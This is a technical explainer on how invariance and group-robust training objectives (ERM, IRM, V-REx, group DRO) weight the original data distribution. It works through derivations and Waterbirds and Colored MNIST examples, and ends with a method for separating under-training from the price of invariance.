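# How invariance and group-robust training weight the original data distribution

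## Environments, groups and the objectives trained on them

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on one body of data and test it on more data of the same kind. Training lowers the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. This works well when the data at deployment resemble the training data. Otherwise it can fail badly, because a model can reach a low average loss by relying on cues that hold only in the training set. Invariance methods and group-robust methods try to prevent this by dividing the training data into parts and looking for a model that does well on every part, or equally well on all of them. These methods often reduce accuracy on the original data.

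*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset for training models to tell waterbirds from landbirds, in which the type of bird is deliberately correlated with the background. Its images combine birds cut from one photo collection with backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, so a classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right.

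The *original distribution* is the data distribution that the developers first intended the model to learn, which here means bird photographs in those 95-to-5 proportions. An *environment* is one of several data distributions that a training objective treats separately. Environments can come from different places, times or measuring conditions, and many papers call them "domains". A *group* is a subset of a dataset that serves as an environment, usually the examples with one combination of class and attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. The largest contains 3,498 landbirds on land and the smallest contains 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). The *risk* Rₑ(θ) is the expected loss on environment e of a model with parameters θ.

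### Four objectives

The objectives differ in how they combine the risks of m environments. In an invented example, two equally large collections of photographs each contain two kinds of bird in equal numbers. The background matches the bird in 95% of the first collection, which is the original one, and in 80% of the second, which comes from another country. One classifier uses only the background and misclassifies 5% of the first collection and 20% of the second. Another uses only the bird's shape and misclassifies 15% of each.

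**Empirical risk minimization (ERM)** minimizes the average loss over all training examples. With n examples in total and nₑ of them from environment e, the objective is

minimize over θ: Σₑ (nₑ/n) · Rₑ(θ)

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is meant to give good average performance on data that look like the pooled training set. The background classifier averages 12.5% error and the shape classifier 15%, so ERM selects the background classifier. Some texts, such as Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), define ERM slightly differently, giving each of the m environments the same weight, 1/m. The two definitions agree only when the environments are equally large, which is rarely true of a dataset in its natural proportions.

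**Invariant risk minimization (IRM)** comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a final classifier w, which turns features into a prediction:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must minimize Rₑ(v∘Φ) over all classifiers v, for every e

Invariance training aims to keep only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. In the invented example, an image with a water background shows a waterbird with probability 95% in the first environment and 80% in the second. The best classifier based on background therefore differs between the two, so background fails the condition. Shape predicts the correct bird 85% of the time in both, so it passes. For this to work well, each environment has to contain both classes. Every image in a single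 Waterbirds group has the same label, so always predicting that label would be optimal within the group.

The condition on w places one optimization inside another, which is hard to carry out with a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, **IRMv1**. It fixes the final classifier at the number 1 and adds a penalty on a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes:

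minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when no rescaling of the model's output would lower the loss in that environment. A background classifier fitted to both collections together would put the probability at 87.5%, which is too low for the first collection and too high for the second, so both derivatives are nonzero and the penalty grows with λ. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) notes that many later methods build on this penalty. Zhao treats it as a heuristic relaxation that is sensitive to scaling and to how the optimization runs, and that caution seems right for large networks.

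**Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx)** drops the separate classifier and works on the risks directly:

minimize over θ: (1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(θ) + β · Var(R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ))

The aim here is to make the risks equal as well as low, on the reasoning that a model whose loss barely changes between the training environments will also maintain its performance under larger changes of the same kind. If error rates stand in for risks, the background classifier's 5% and 20% have a variance of about 0.0056, and the shape classifier's variance is zero. The objective favors the shape classifier once β exceeds about 4.4. The paper that introduced the method, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), sums the risks, whereas the formula above averages them. The only effect is to rescale β by a factor of m, which matters when comparing settings between papers.

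**Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO)** minimizes the risk of the worst environment:

minimize over θ: maxₑ Rₑ(θ)

Group DRO is meant to protect against any change in the mix of groups. Sagawa and colleagues start from the worst loss over all possible mixtures of the groups. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the worst group, so the objective reduces to the loss on that group. The background classifier's worst-group error is 20% and the shape classifier's is 15%, so group DRO selects the shape classifier.

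In this small case IRM, V-REx with a large enough β, and group DRO all arrive at the shape classifier, but they rest on different assumptions. Group DRO suits deployments where the same groups appear in different proportions. IRM needs environments that change the misleading cue but not the true relation. Zhao warns that if the environments are arbitrary slices of a dataset, unrelated to the shift at deployment, a robust objective may produce the wrong kind of robustness. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, under regularity conditions, the solution of worst-case training is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of some weighted average of the environment risks. In their example, every such average leads to a model that relies on the unstable feature, so worst-case training also fails to find the invariance.

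One consequence is already visible in the invented case. On the original collection, accuracy drops from 95% to 85%.

### How the original distribution becomes one environment among many

Under ERM, the original distribution is the training set. Developers change this by adding altered copies of the data or splitting the data they have.

Altered copies are common in work on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image computed so that a model misclassifies it. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) treated each type of attack as a domain and applied V-REx across the domains. One of their training setups had four domains: the unperturbed images and three attacked versions of them. All the unperturbed images remain in the dataset, and the attacked copies have the same labels. But the unperturbed images count for less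 than in ordinary training, where they are the only training data.

In language models, paraphrased prompts are a close counterpart to environments and groups. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, distinguishes fine-tuning on one template per dataset from fine-tuning on several, where each example appears in more than one phrasing. Although the phrasings had the same meaning, at least two of them produced gradients of opposite sign for 57% of the trainable parameters. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their magnitude, so the original wording and its paraphrases conflict even under a plain average, without a robust objective.

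Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, treat each rewording of a question as a group, and their ideal target is the worst case over all rewordings. They note that this differs in practice from ordinary group DRO, which starts from a fixed partition of existing data, because their groups come from operations such as paraphrasing and changing the answer format.

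Developers label each example in a dataset with its group and then change the groups' natural proportions, without adding new examples. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) studied equal proportions, reached by sampling small groups more often or discarding examples from large ones. For Waterbirds, equal proportions raise the share of waterbirds on land from about 1% to 25%. Group DRO instead uses adversarial proportions, shifting weight during training toward whichever groups currently have high loss.

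After a split, the original distribution is a mixture of the environments and need not be an environment itself. If group e makes up a share pₑ of the natural data, the risk on the original distribution is Σₑ pₑRₑ(θ). Group DRO minimizes the worst risk over all possible sets of shares, of which the natural set is only one. This limits the risk on the original distribution, because an average of group risks can't exceed the largest of them. But once the common groups' risks are below that maximum, the objective doesn't reward reducing them further, even if those groups account for nearly all the data.

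Group DRO is now used at several stages of language-model training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into bins by difficulty and minimizes the loss of the worst bin, on the grounds that frequent or easy prompts can dominate an average. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists uses in preference alignment, in distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and in choosing the mix of pre-training data. DoReMi, a method for choosing that mix, runs group DRO on a small proxy model to set the weight of each data source.

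### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Two figures usually describe the result. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Average accuracy* is the accuracy over all the groups, and its meaning depends on how they are weighted. The background-only bird classifier gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, although its average accuracy is 95% when the groups are in their natural proportions.

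Sagawa and colleagues gave the Waterbirds test set different group proportions from the training set, placing each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. To report average accuracy, they weighted each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same convention. This weighted average measures accuracy on the original distribution, which an unweighted average over the test images would not.

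| Training on Waterbirds (Sagawa and colleagues) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Group DRO cuts error on the worst group from 36.3% to 8.6%, but raises error on the original distribution from 3.0% to 6.5%. Most people who cared about waterbirds on land would probably accept that trade-off. It is less clear whether the full increase in error on the original distribution was necessary.

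Some loss of accuracy on the original data is unavoidable. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small regression example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. In their first environment, where the noise in Y has variance 10, a predictor that uses both variables has a mean squared error of about 0.91. The predictor that uses X₁ alone has an error of 10, but it is the only one whose error stays bounded when X₂ can change arbitrarily between environments. Giving the first environment more weight would lower the error there only by making the predictor use X₂ again.

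Other losses look avoidable. Tang and colleagues trained a vision-language model by reinforcement learning. On a set of medical image questions called RAD, it scored 73.5% when trained with one prompt template and 71.0% when trained with five. Their own method used the same five templates but changed the reward and added a consistency term. It scored 72.6% on the standard prompts and 73.4% on reworded prompts, where plain five-template training scored 69.7%. At least part of the original drop was therefore not necessary for handling reworded prompts, although the comparison does not show how much of it came from the weight on the original template.

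The Waterbirds results are harder to interpret. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues added a term to group DRO that gives small groups extra emphasis, and worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The background is informative in the original data, so a model that stops using it should lose some accuracy. But when they made the term stronger still, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones, as one would expect if the large groups were by then getting too little weight. A drop in accuracy on the original distribution therefore doesn't by itself show whether training gave that distribution too little weight or whether robustness requires the loss.

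## The weight each objective gives the original distribution

Neural networks learn in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient ∇Rₑ(θ) of each environment's risk, which points in the direction where that risk rises fastest, and moves the parameters θ the opposite way. With several environments, the step combines their gradients:

θ ← θ − η Σₑ wₑ ∇Rₑ(θ)

Here η is the step size and wₑ is the *effective weight* of environment e. Developers rarely set wₑ directly. The objective determines it, and under most robust objectives wₑ changes as the risks change.

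If the original distribution is environment 1, a small step changes its risk by approximately

ΔR₁ ≈ −η [ w₁‖∇R₁‖² + Σₑ≠₁ wₑ (∇R₁ · ∇Rₑ) ]

The first term in the brackets is what the model learns from the original data. The second is what it learns about the original distribution from the other environments. The second term helps when the gradients from those environments point roughly the same way as the original distribution's gradient, and hurts when they point against it. So the model can still improve on the original distribution when that distribution has a small weight, but mostly as a side effect of training on the other environments.

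This section uses the same invented example for all the objectives, with four environments whose risks are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, for a mean of 0.7. The original distribution is the environment with a risk of 0.1. It plausibly has the lowest risk because unperturbed images are easier to classify than attacked ones, and a model has often trained on the original data before anyone adds other environments.

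### Averaging over environments

The plain average, (1/m) Σₑ Rₑ(θ), gives every environment a weight of 1/m. The original distribution has weight 1 on its own, 0.5 with one added environment, 0.25 with three added, and 0.05 with nineteen added. The weight depends only on the number of environments, so three nearly identical attacks dilute the original as much as three very different ones.

This dilution is mild because the original distribution keeps a fixed, positive weight. Training for four times as many steps would give the original distribution's gradient the same total weight as before.

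Averaging by environment can also change the weight of unaltered data. *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) introduces a benchmark with 7,840 training examples in one environment and 160 in another. Pooling the examples would give the large environment 98% of the weight. The paper's version of ERM gives each environment half of the weight, so an example in the small environment counts 49 times as much as one in the large environment.

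### Variance penalties and negative weights

V-REx adds β times the variance of the risks to their average. Write R̄ for the mean risk and use the population variance, (1/m) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)². To find the effective weight, differentiate the objective with respect to a single risk Rₑ. The average contributes 1/m. The variance contributes (2/m)(Rₑ − R̄): changing Rₑ also moves the mean, but deviations from a mean add up to zero, so that effect cancels. By the chain rule, the weight on ∇Rₑ is

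wₑ = (1/m) · (1 + 2β(Rₑ − R̄))

The weights add up to 1. An environment's weight is more than 1/m if its risk is above average and less than 1/m if its risk is below average. It is negative when R̄ − Rₑ exceeds 1/(2β).

In the example, the original distribution's risk is 0.6 below the mean. Its weight is 0.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.10 at β = 0.5 and 0.25 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.05 at β = 1. The weight is negative when β is above about 0.83, and the original's own term in the update then pushes its risk up.

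The threshold depends on how the developer writes the formula. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* sums the risks, so the gap has to exceed m/(2β), and the original distribution's weight in the example turns negative only at β ≈ 3.3. If the code averages the risks but uses the sample variance, which divides by m − 1, the weight turns negative at β = 0.625.

These thresholds are low compared with the values researchers use. On Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits, the paper searched penalty weights from 100 to 1,000,000 with two training environments. Under its formula, at β = 100 the easier environment has a negative weight once its risk is more than 0.01 below the mean.

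The negative weight is deliberate. In Colored MNIST, color predicts the label better than shape does during training, and the relation reverses at test time. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, while V-REx reached 71.5% and 68.7%. A model that relies on color does best where color is most reliable, and raising the risk there can reduce that reliance. But the weight depends only on the risks, so it is the same whether an environment's risk is low because of a misleading cue or because the model has learned the task well.

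Weights can also differ widely when risks are nearly equal. With four environments and β = 100, the original distribution has a weight of −0.25 if its risk is 0.01 below the mean. A developer who looks only at the risks at the end of training could easily miss the negative weight.

**Minimax REx**, from the same paper, makes the negative weights explicit. It minimizes the worst weighted sum of the risks, where the weights add up to 1 and none is below a chosen number λ_min:

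minimize over θ: max Σₑ λₑ Rₑ(θ), subject to Σₑ λₑ = 1 and λₑ ≥ λ_min

The maximum puts as much weight as possible on the environment with the largest risk, which gets 1 − (m − 1)λ_min, and every other environment gets λ_min. At λ_min = 0 this is group DRO. At λ_min = −0.1, the example's weights are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 1.3. These weights don't depend on how far the other risks are below the largest, so an original distribution with a risk of 1.29 would have the same negative weight as one with a risk of 0.1. The paper recommends V-REx for practical use because its weights change smoothly as the risks approach each other and training is more stable.

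### Group DRO and the weight of zero

Group DRO's objective is the largest risk, so in principle the worst environment has weight 1 and the others have 0. Switching all the weight whenever a different environment becomes the worst would make training erratic. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced for large networks therefore keeps a weight qₑ for each environment and changes it gradually:

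qₑ ← qₑ · exp(γRₑ) / Σⱼ qⱼ · exp(γRⱼ)

The model then takes a step with wₑ = qₑ. The constant γ sets how fast the weights change, and the denominator keeps their sum at 1.

If the four weights start out equal, γ = 0.01, each update uses all four risks and the risks stay fixed, then qₑ is proportional to exp(0.01 · T · Rₑ) after T updates. Under these assumptions, the original has 12.4% of the weight after 100 updates and about 0.2% after 500. Idrissi and colleagues fixed γ at 0.1 in their experiments, which would reduce the original's weight to about 0.2% in 50 updates. A group's weight depends on the sum of all its past risks, so a group that was easy early in training still has a low weight later. Idrissi and colleagues describe the weight less exactly, as proportional to the group's current error.

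Real risks don't stay fixed. The worst environment improves as its weight grows, and usually several environments end up tied. The weights at that point follow from rewriting the problem with an extra variable L:

minimize L over θ and L, subject to Rₑ(θ) ≤ L for every e

In standard optimization theory, each constraint has a multiplier λₑ ≥ 0. At a solution, Σₑ λₑ = 1, Σₑ λₑ∇Rₑ = 0, and λₑ(L − Rₑ) = 0 for every e. The last condition means that an environment whose risk is below the maximum has weight zero.

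The same conclusion follows without multipliers. If the risk on the original distribution is below the maximum at a solution, it stays below after any sufficiently small change in the parameters, so the maximum near that point doesn't depend on the original distribution. Deleting the original data would therefore leave the model at a local minimum. Anything the model still learns about the original distribution comes from the other environments.

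Group-robust training can give zero weight to most of a dataset. If the two rare groups in Waterbirds tie for the highest risk, the other two groups, which contain 95% of the training images, have zero weight at the solution.

How much this matters depends on how closely the gradients align. The cosine between two gradients is a simple measure of this. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The last column assumes that all four gradients have the same length and that each of the other three has the same cosine c with the original's. It gives the value that c must exceed for the original's risk to fall.

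| Objective | Original (0.1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | Original improves if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| V-REx, β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| V-REx, β = 1 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| V-REx, β = 10 | −2.75 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 0.73 |
| Minimax REx, λ_min = −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| Group DRO, 100 updates | 0.124 | 0.186 | 0.277 | 0.413 | −0.14 |
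| Group DRO, 500 updates | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.865 | 0.00 |

Under group DRO, or V-REx with a small β, performance on the original distribution improves even if the environments' gradients agree only slightly. Under V-REx with β = 10, it improves only if they agree closely. Some agreement is likely because an image and its attacked copy show the same object, but how much accuracy models lose on unperturbed images has to be measured. These conditions assume that the gradients have equal lengths, which is a simplification because an environment with a low risk often has a small gradient too.

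### The gradient penalty in IRMv1

IRMv1 has no effective weights in this sense. Write Dₑ for the derivative that it penalizes, that of environment e's risk with respect to the scale of the model's output. The gradient of the objective is

Σₑ [ ∇Rₑ + 2λDₑ∇Dₑ ]

The first part weights every environment equally. The second part contains ∇Dₑ, the gradient of a derivative, which is generally not a multiple of ∇Rₑ. Reweighting the risks cannot reproduce this second part.

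Squared error shows the difference. If the model outputs f(x) and the correct value is y, then

∇Rₑ = E[ 2(f − y) ∇f ] and ∇Dₑ = E[ (4f − 2y) ∇f ]

where E is the average over the environment's examples. An example that the model predicts perfectly, with f = y, adds nothing to ∇Rₑ but adds 2y∇f to ∇Dₑ. If the model's outputs are too large on average in that environment, so that Dₑ is positive, the penalty shrinks the output on this example as well, although it was already right. Reweighting changes how much each environment counts, whereas this penalty also changes what the model learns from each example.

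A large penalty coefficient λ also slows learning from the risks in every environment, including the original. With λ = 10,000, the penalty term is usually far larger than the risk term, so the learning rate has to be lowered to keep training stable. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* lowered the learning rate in proportion when it raised the penalty weight partway through training. The penalty then has roughly the same influence on each step as before, but the risk term's influence falls to 1/λ of what it was. The model therefore needs 10,000 steps to learn from the risks what it previously learned in one.

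This matters because bad models can also have a small penalty. A model that outputs zero for every input has Dₑ = 0 in every environment, because multiplying zero by any number leaves it unchanged. With two classes, its loss is also the same in every environment, so the variance penalty of V-REx is zero too. Only the risk term distinguishes this useless model from a good one.

The paper's experiments fit this account. On Colored MNIST, raising either penalty before the model had learned predictive features drove it toward constant predictions. Raising the penalty too late also failed, because the network had by then memorized the training examples, so every loss was close to zero and both penalties had almost no gradient. Raising it after about 100 epochs (passes through the data), around when overfitting began, worked best. The hypothesis came from these same runs, so it needs a test on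 another task.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyzed how a model's use of a misleading feature changes as the penalty grows. They treated group DRO as a reweighting that reduces the feature's use at small strengths but may never eliminate it. For V-REx, they predicted a gradual decline, with some use of the feature remaining at any finite β. This fits the weight formula, in which the correction shrinks as the risks converge. For IRM, they found higher-order terms and predicted that use of the feature could fall and rise again, and could drop sharply at large λ. Their experiments with small networks showed the same patterns. In one experiment, strong penalties damaged the stable features sooner with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, presumably because small samples make the environments look more different than they are.

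### Worst-case training as training on a different dataset

Group DRO's weights are never negative, so we can read them as the proportions of a dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that a worst-case solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the risks. In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) removed one of that result's regularity conditions and extended it to infinite families of distributions, such as all small perturbations of a set of images.

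The first theorem assumes only that the risks are differentiable at the minimum, and its proof is short. If no mixture of the gradients were zero there, some direction would lower all the risks at once. A small step in that direction would lower the largest risk, so the point wouldn't be a minimum.

Conversely, a local minimum of the average loss on some mixture is also a local minimum of a worst-case problem, but one that minimizes the largest Rₑ − rₑ instead of the largest Rₑ. Each constant rₑ is an allowance for how high the risk on environment e may be, and here it equals that risk at the minimum. Choosing a dataset's proportions therefore implicitly sets how much worse the model may do on one environment than on another.

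When the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), the two problems are equivalent. Neural networks' losses are not convex, so the first theorem guarantees only a point with zero gradient. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter w, where the two risks are essentially tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w). The larger of the two is smallest at w = 0, but their equal-weight average has a local *maximum* there, so ordinary training on the mixture would move away from the solution. They expect this to be rare in large networks, whose loss surfaces curve only weakly downward during training, but say a firm conclusion needs more evidence. *MixMax* (2024) avoids the problem by optimizing over all bounded functions instead of a network's parameters. For such functions, fitting a model to the best mixture solves group DRO, and with cross-entropy or squared error one can find that mixture by maximizing a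 concave function. The practical versions have to model how the inputs differ between groups, which can take a lot of data.

Group DRO has roughly the same result as ordinary training on a dataset with different proportions of each group. If the original distribution's risk is below the maximum, that dataset contains none of the original data. V-REx and minimax REx can give a distribution a negative weight, and then no equivalent dataset exists, because a dataset can't contain a negative number of examples.

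Słowik and Bottou illustrate the change with a linear classifier for a majority and a minority whose correct decision boundaries differ. ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, and worst-case training gave 83% and 82%. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but these averages count the two groups equally. On the original distribution, worst-case training lowers accuracy if the majority makes up more than about 63% of the data. With a majority of 90%, accuracy would drop from 93.1% to 82.9%.

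All this assumes that the model can't fit all the training data. A weight multiplies a gradient, and if every training loss is close to zero, so are the gradients, and the weights have little effect. When Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to convergence on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, ERM and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group, with averages of 94.8% and 94.7%. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, group DRO was much more accurate than ERM on the worst group (86.7% versus 37.8%) but less accurate on average (93.5% versus 95.8%).

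### When the weights correct themselves

A natural objection is that none of this should do lasting harm, because if training gives the original distribution too little weight, the model's risk on that distribution rises, which increases the weight again.

If the algorithm gives one environment slightly more weight after training has reached a minimum, the model moves to a new minimum with lower weighted risk under the new weights. If the weighted risk isn't also lower under the old weights, the risk in the environment that gained weight must have fallen. Słowik and Bottou prove this without assuming convex losses.

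The correction exists, but it may start late. In the four-environment example, with V-REx at β = 1 and the other three risks held fixed, the original distribution's weight becomes positive when its risk reaches 0.23, more than twice the starting value, and returns to a quarter only at 0.9. At β = 10, the weight stays negative until the risk reaches 0.83. Group DRO's weights are even less responsive after 500 updates. The original's weight starts to grow only when its risk exceeds roughly the weighted average of all the risks, which by then is about 1.24.

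The original distribution's weight can also recover slowly, because the update accumulates past risks. After those 500 updates, the worst environment has about 400 times the original's weight. If the original's risk then jumped to 1.5 while that environment's stayed at 1.3, the original's weight would need another 3,000 updates to catch up, and training might well end before then.

More fundamentally, the correction stops once the objective's target is met. Under group DRO, the original only has to do no worse than the worst environment, and under V-REx with a large β, it has to do about as well as the others. Neither target depends on the accuracy the model could have reached on the original. In Słowik and Bottou's linear example, the correction worked as intended and the two groups ended up almost level, but the majority had still lost 14 percentage points.

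This does the most harm when one environment is inherently hard. Słowik and Bottou's 2021 version describes data from bad cameras, on which every model has a high loss. Group DRO then optimizes almost entirely for those data, and can make performance everywhere else nearly as bad for only small gains on them. If no model could achieve a risk below 1.2 on the fourth environment, the original distribution's risk could rise from 0.1 to almost 1.2, and its weight at the solution would still be zero.

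The same analysis covers the case where giving the hard environment more weight doesn't improve the model's performance on it. Because the environment's risk stays high, the algorithm keeps raising its weight until the other environments receive almost none. Słowik and Bottou interpret the lack of progress as a sign that the model has reached the best performance it can get from that environment's data, in which case more weight can't help.

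V-REx has a similar weakness, because it can't distinguish underfitting from noise in the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tested this on a version of Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, where X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. When only the noise in Y differs between environments, a linear model that relies on X₁ has unequal risks even if it has learned the true relation exactly. The risks are equal only for a model that predicts from X₂ alone, the unstable feature that the method should remove. In one such setting, the mean squared error in the weight on X₂ was about 19 for REx and 0.1 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk, to allow for the noise, did not solve the problem.

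Self-correction is therefore most reliable when the environments are about equally hard, because performance on the original data then can't fall much without making them the worst environment. Original data are often easier than the environments developers add. When they are, a model can lose much of its accuracy on them before their weight increases.

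## Telling under-training from the price of invariance

A model that loses accuracy on the original distribution may have had too little training on it, or it may have stopped using features that the developers wanted it to drop. Three risks on the original distribution help to separate these causes. R₁* is the lowest risk the model could reach there if no other environment mattered. R₁ʳ is the lowest it could reach there while also having the robustness the developers want. R₁(θ) is the risk of the model they actually trained. The whole loss is then

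R₁(θ) − R₁* = (R₁ʳ − R₁*) + (R₁(θ) − R₁ʳ)

The difference R₁ʳ − R₁* is the *price of invariance*. Every robust model has at least this much excess loss on the original distribution, so giving that distribution more weight can reduce it only by sacrificing robustness. The remainder, R₁(θ) − R₁ʳ, is avoidable in principle. It is *under-training* if more weight or more samples would remove it without reducing robustness, but a badly tuned penalty can also cause it. The remainder is negative when a model still uses features it was supposed to drop and so beats every robust model on the original data.

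How much performance a model must give up on the original data to be robust depends on how robustness is defined. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes IRM as discarding every environment-specific correlation, so the model must drop such a cue even if it was useful in the original data. Group DRO lets a model keep an unstable cue as long as doing so doesn't hurt performance on the worst group.

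### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, the training accuracy a model gives up to be invariant can be computed exactly. Arjovsky and colleagues gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. They colored each image red or green to match the final label, except for a random 20% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test environment, the color doesn't match the label in 90% of images.

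A classifier that uses only shape can therefore get at most 75% right in any environment. One that uses only color gets 80% and 90% right in the two training environments and 10% at test. Adding shape to color doesn't raise the training accuracy, because when the two disagree, color is right more often than shape, 57% of the time in the first training environment and 75% in the second. If the original distribution is an equal mix of the two training environments, the best possible accuracy is 85% with color and 75% without it, so the price of invariance is 10 percentage points.

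The measured drop was larger. Training accuracy was 87.4% with ERM and 70.8% with IRM, a difference of 16.6 points. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained an ERM model on grayscale images, which can't use color at all, and it reached 73.5%. With that figure the drop can be split up:

| Part of the drop from ERM to IRM | Points |
|---|---|
| ERM's accuracy above the 85% ceiling | 2.4 |
| Price of invariance, from 85% to 75% | 10.0 |
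| Grayscale model's shortfall from 75% | 1.5 |
| IRM's shortfall from the grayscale model | 2.7 |

No classifier can average more than 85% on new images of this kind, so the 2.4 points ERM scores above that must come from memorizing training images. Only the last 2.7 points look like under-training caused by the objective. That figure is probably too low, since IRM's accuracy fell to 66.9% at test, which suggests that the model still got some help from color during training.

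Most of the loss was therefore intended. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* likewise concludes that raising the training risks can be necessary. In its V-REx experiments, a penalty weight of β = 100 gave the lowest worst-case risk over the two training environments, so group DRO would select that solution. A stronger penalty raised that risk but made the model rely less on color.

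Worst-case training doesn't help here because color's worst training error (20%) is lower than shape's (25%), so group DRO selects color. In the same paper, group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy in training and 22.3% at test. If V-REx averages the risks across environments and error rates are used as the risks, it selects shape once β exceeds 40.

### The argument that a low weight causes the loss

The case for under-training has three premises and a conclusion:

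1. The robust objective lowers the original distribution's weight.
2. The model can't fit every environment at once.
3. Training on the other environments doesn't teach the model what it now fails to learn from the original.
4. So accuracy on the original distribution falls.

The weight formulas support the claim that the original distribution's weight falls, at least when that distribution is easier than the environments added to it. Longer training can make up for the smaller weight it gets under plain averaging, but not for a weight of zero.

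The claim that the model can't fit everything is more doubtful. Large networks can reach almost zero training loss in every environment, and the weights then have little effect. There may also be one function that is right everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label images, the label depends on the image in much the same way in every environment, so ERM has a good chance of success. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts such as new hospitals or cameras, provides evidence for this. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, models trained on a mixture of original and shifted data did well on both.

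However, a model can fit its training examples and still predict new ones poorly, and developers who use robust objectives often prevent a complete fit on purpose. The *WILDS* experiments, for example, stopped training early so that group DRO's weights would keep their effect.

Transfer between environments is the main objection to the third premise. One way to measure it is to test a model on an environment that had no weight in training. In the benchmark's iWildCam dataset, the task is to identify the animal species in photographs from camera traps, which are motion-activated cameras left in the wild. An ERM model classified 75.7% of new photographs from its training cameras correctly and 71.6% of those from cameras it had never seen, so nearly all of its accuracy transferred. But its macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones, fell from 47.0 to 31.0. The cameras differ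 in their mix of animals, so this isn't a pure measure of transfer, but it suggests that a model learns common cases from other environments much better than rare ones.

Even if all three premises are true, the fall in accuracy may be an unavoidable result of invariance. In Colored MNIST, restoring the weight that V-REx takes from the easier environment would raise accuracy on the training distribution, but the model would go back to using color. The argument can establish that accuracy falls, but experiments are needed to determine whether the fall is avoidable.

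### Varying only the original distribution's weight

Developers can start by training the same model on the original distribution alone, with the same original examples and tuning procedure. This estimates R₁*, and therefore the whole loss.

The tuning procedure alone can change a model's accuracy on the training distribution by several points. In Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, models identify tumor tissue in images from several hospitals. ERM models, which had no invariance penalty, reached 98.7% accuracy on the training hospitals when tuned on data from those hospitals, and 93.2% when tuned on data from a different one. A developer who tuned the reference model one way and the robust model the other could therefore find a 5.5-point gap that the training objective did not cause.

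The next step is to vary the original distribution's weight and nothing else. V-REx and group DRO recompute their weights during training, so it is simplest to add a fixed term to the robust objective J(θ):

minimize over θ: [ J(θ) + α · R₁(θ) ] / (1 + α)

Dividing by 1 + α keeps the extra term from making every step larger. The developer trains the model at several values of α, keeping the penalty strength and number of steps fixed, and looks at what happens elsewhere.

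| Original distribution as α rises | Other environments, including one held out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | No worse | Under-training |
| Improves | Worse | Price of invariance, or a model that is too small |
| No change | No change | Something other than the weight |

In the middle row, if a larger model improves accuracy on the original distribution without losing accuracy elsewhere, capacity was the limit. If neither result changes in the last row, the next things to check are the penalty strength, the learning rate and the amount of data.

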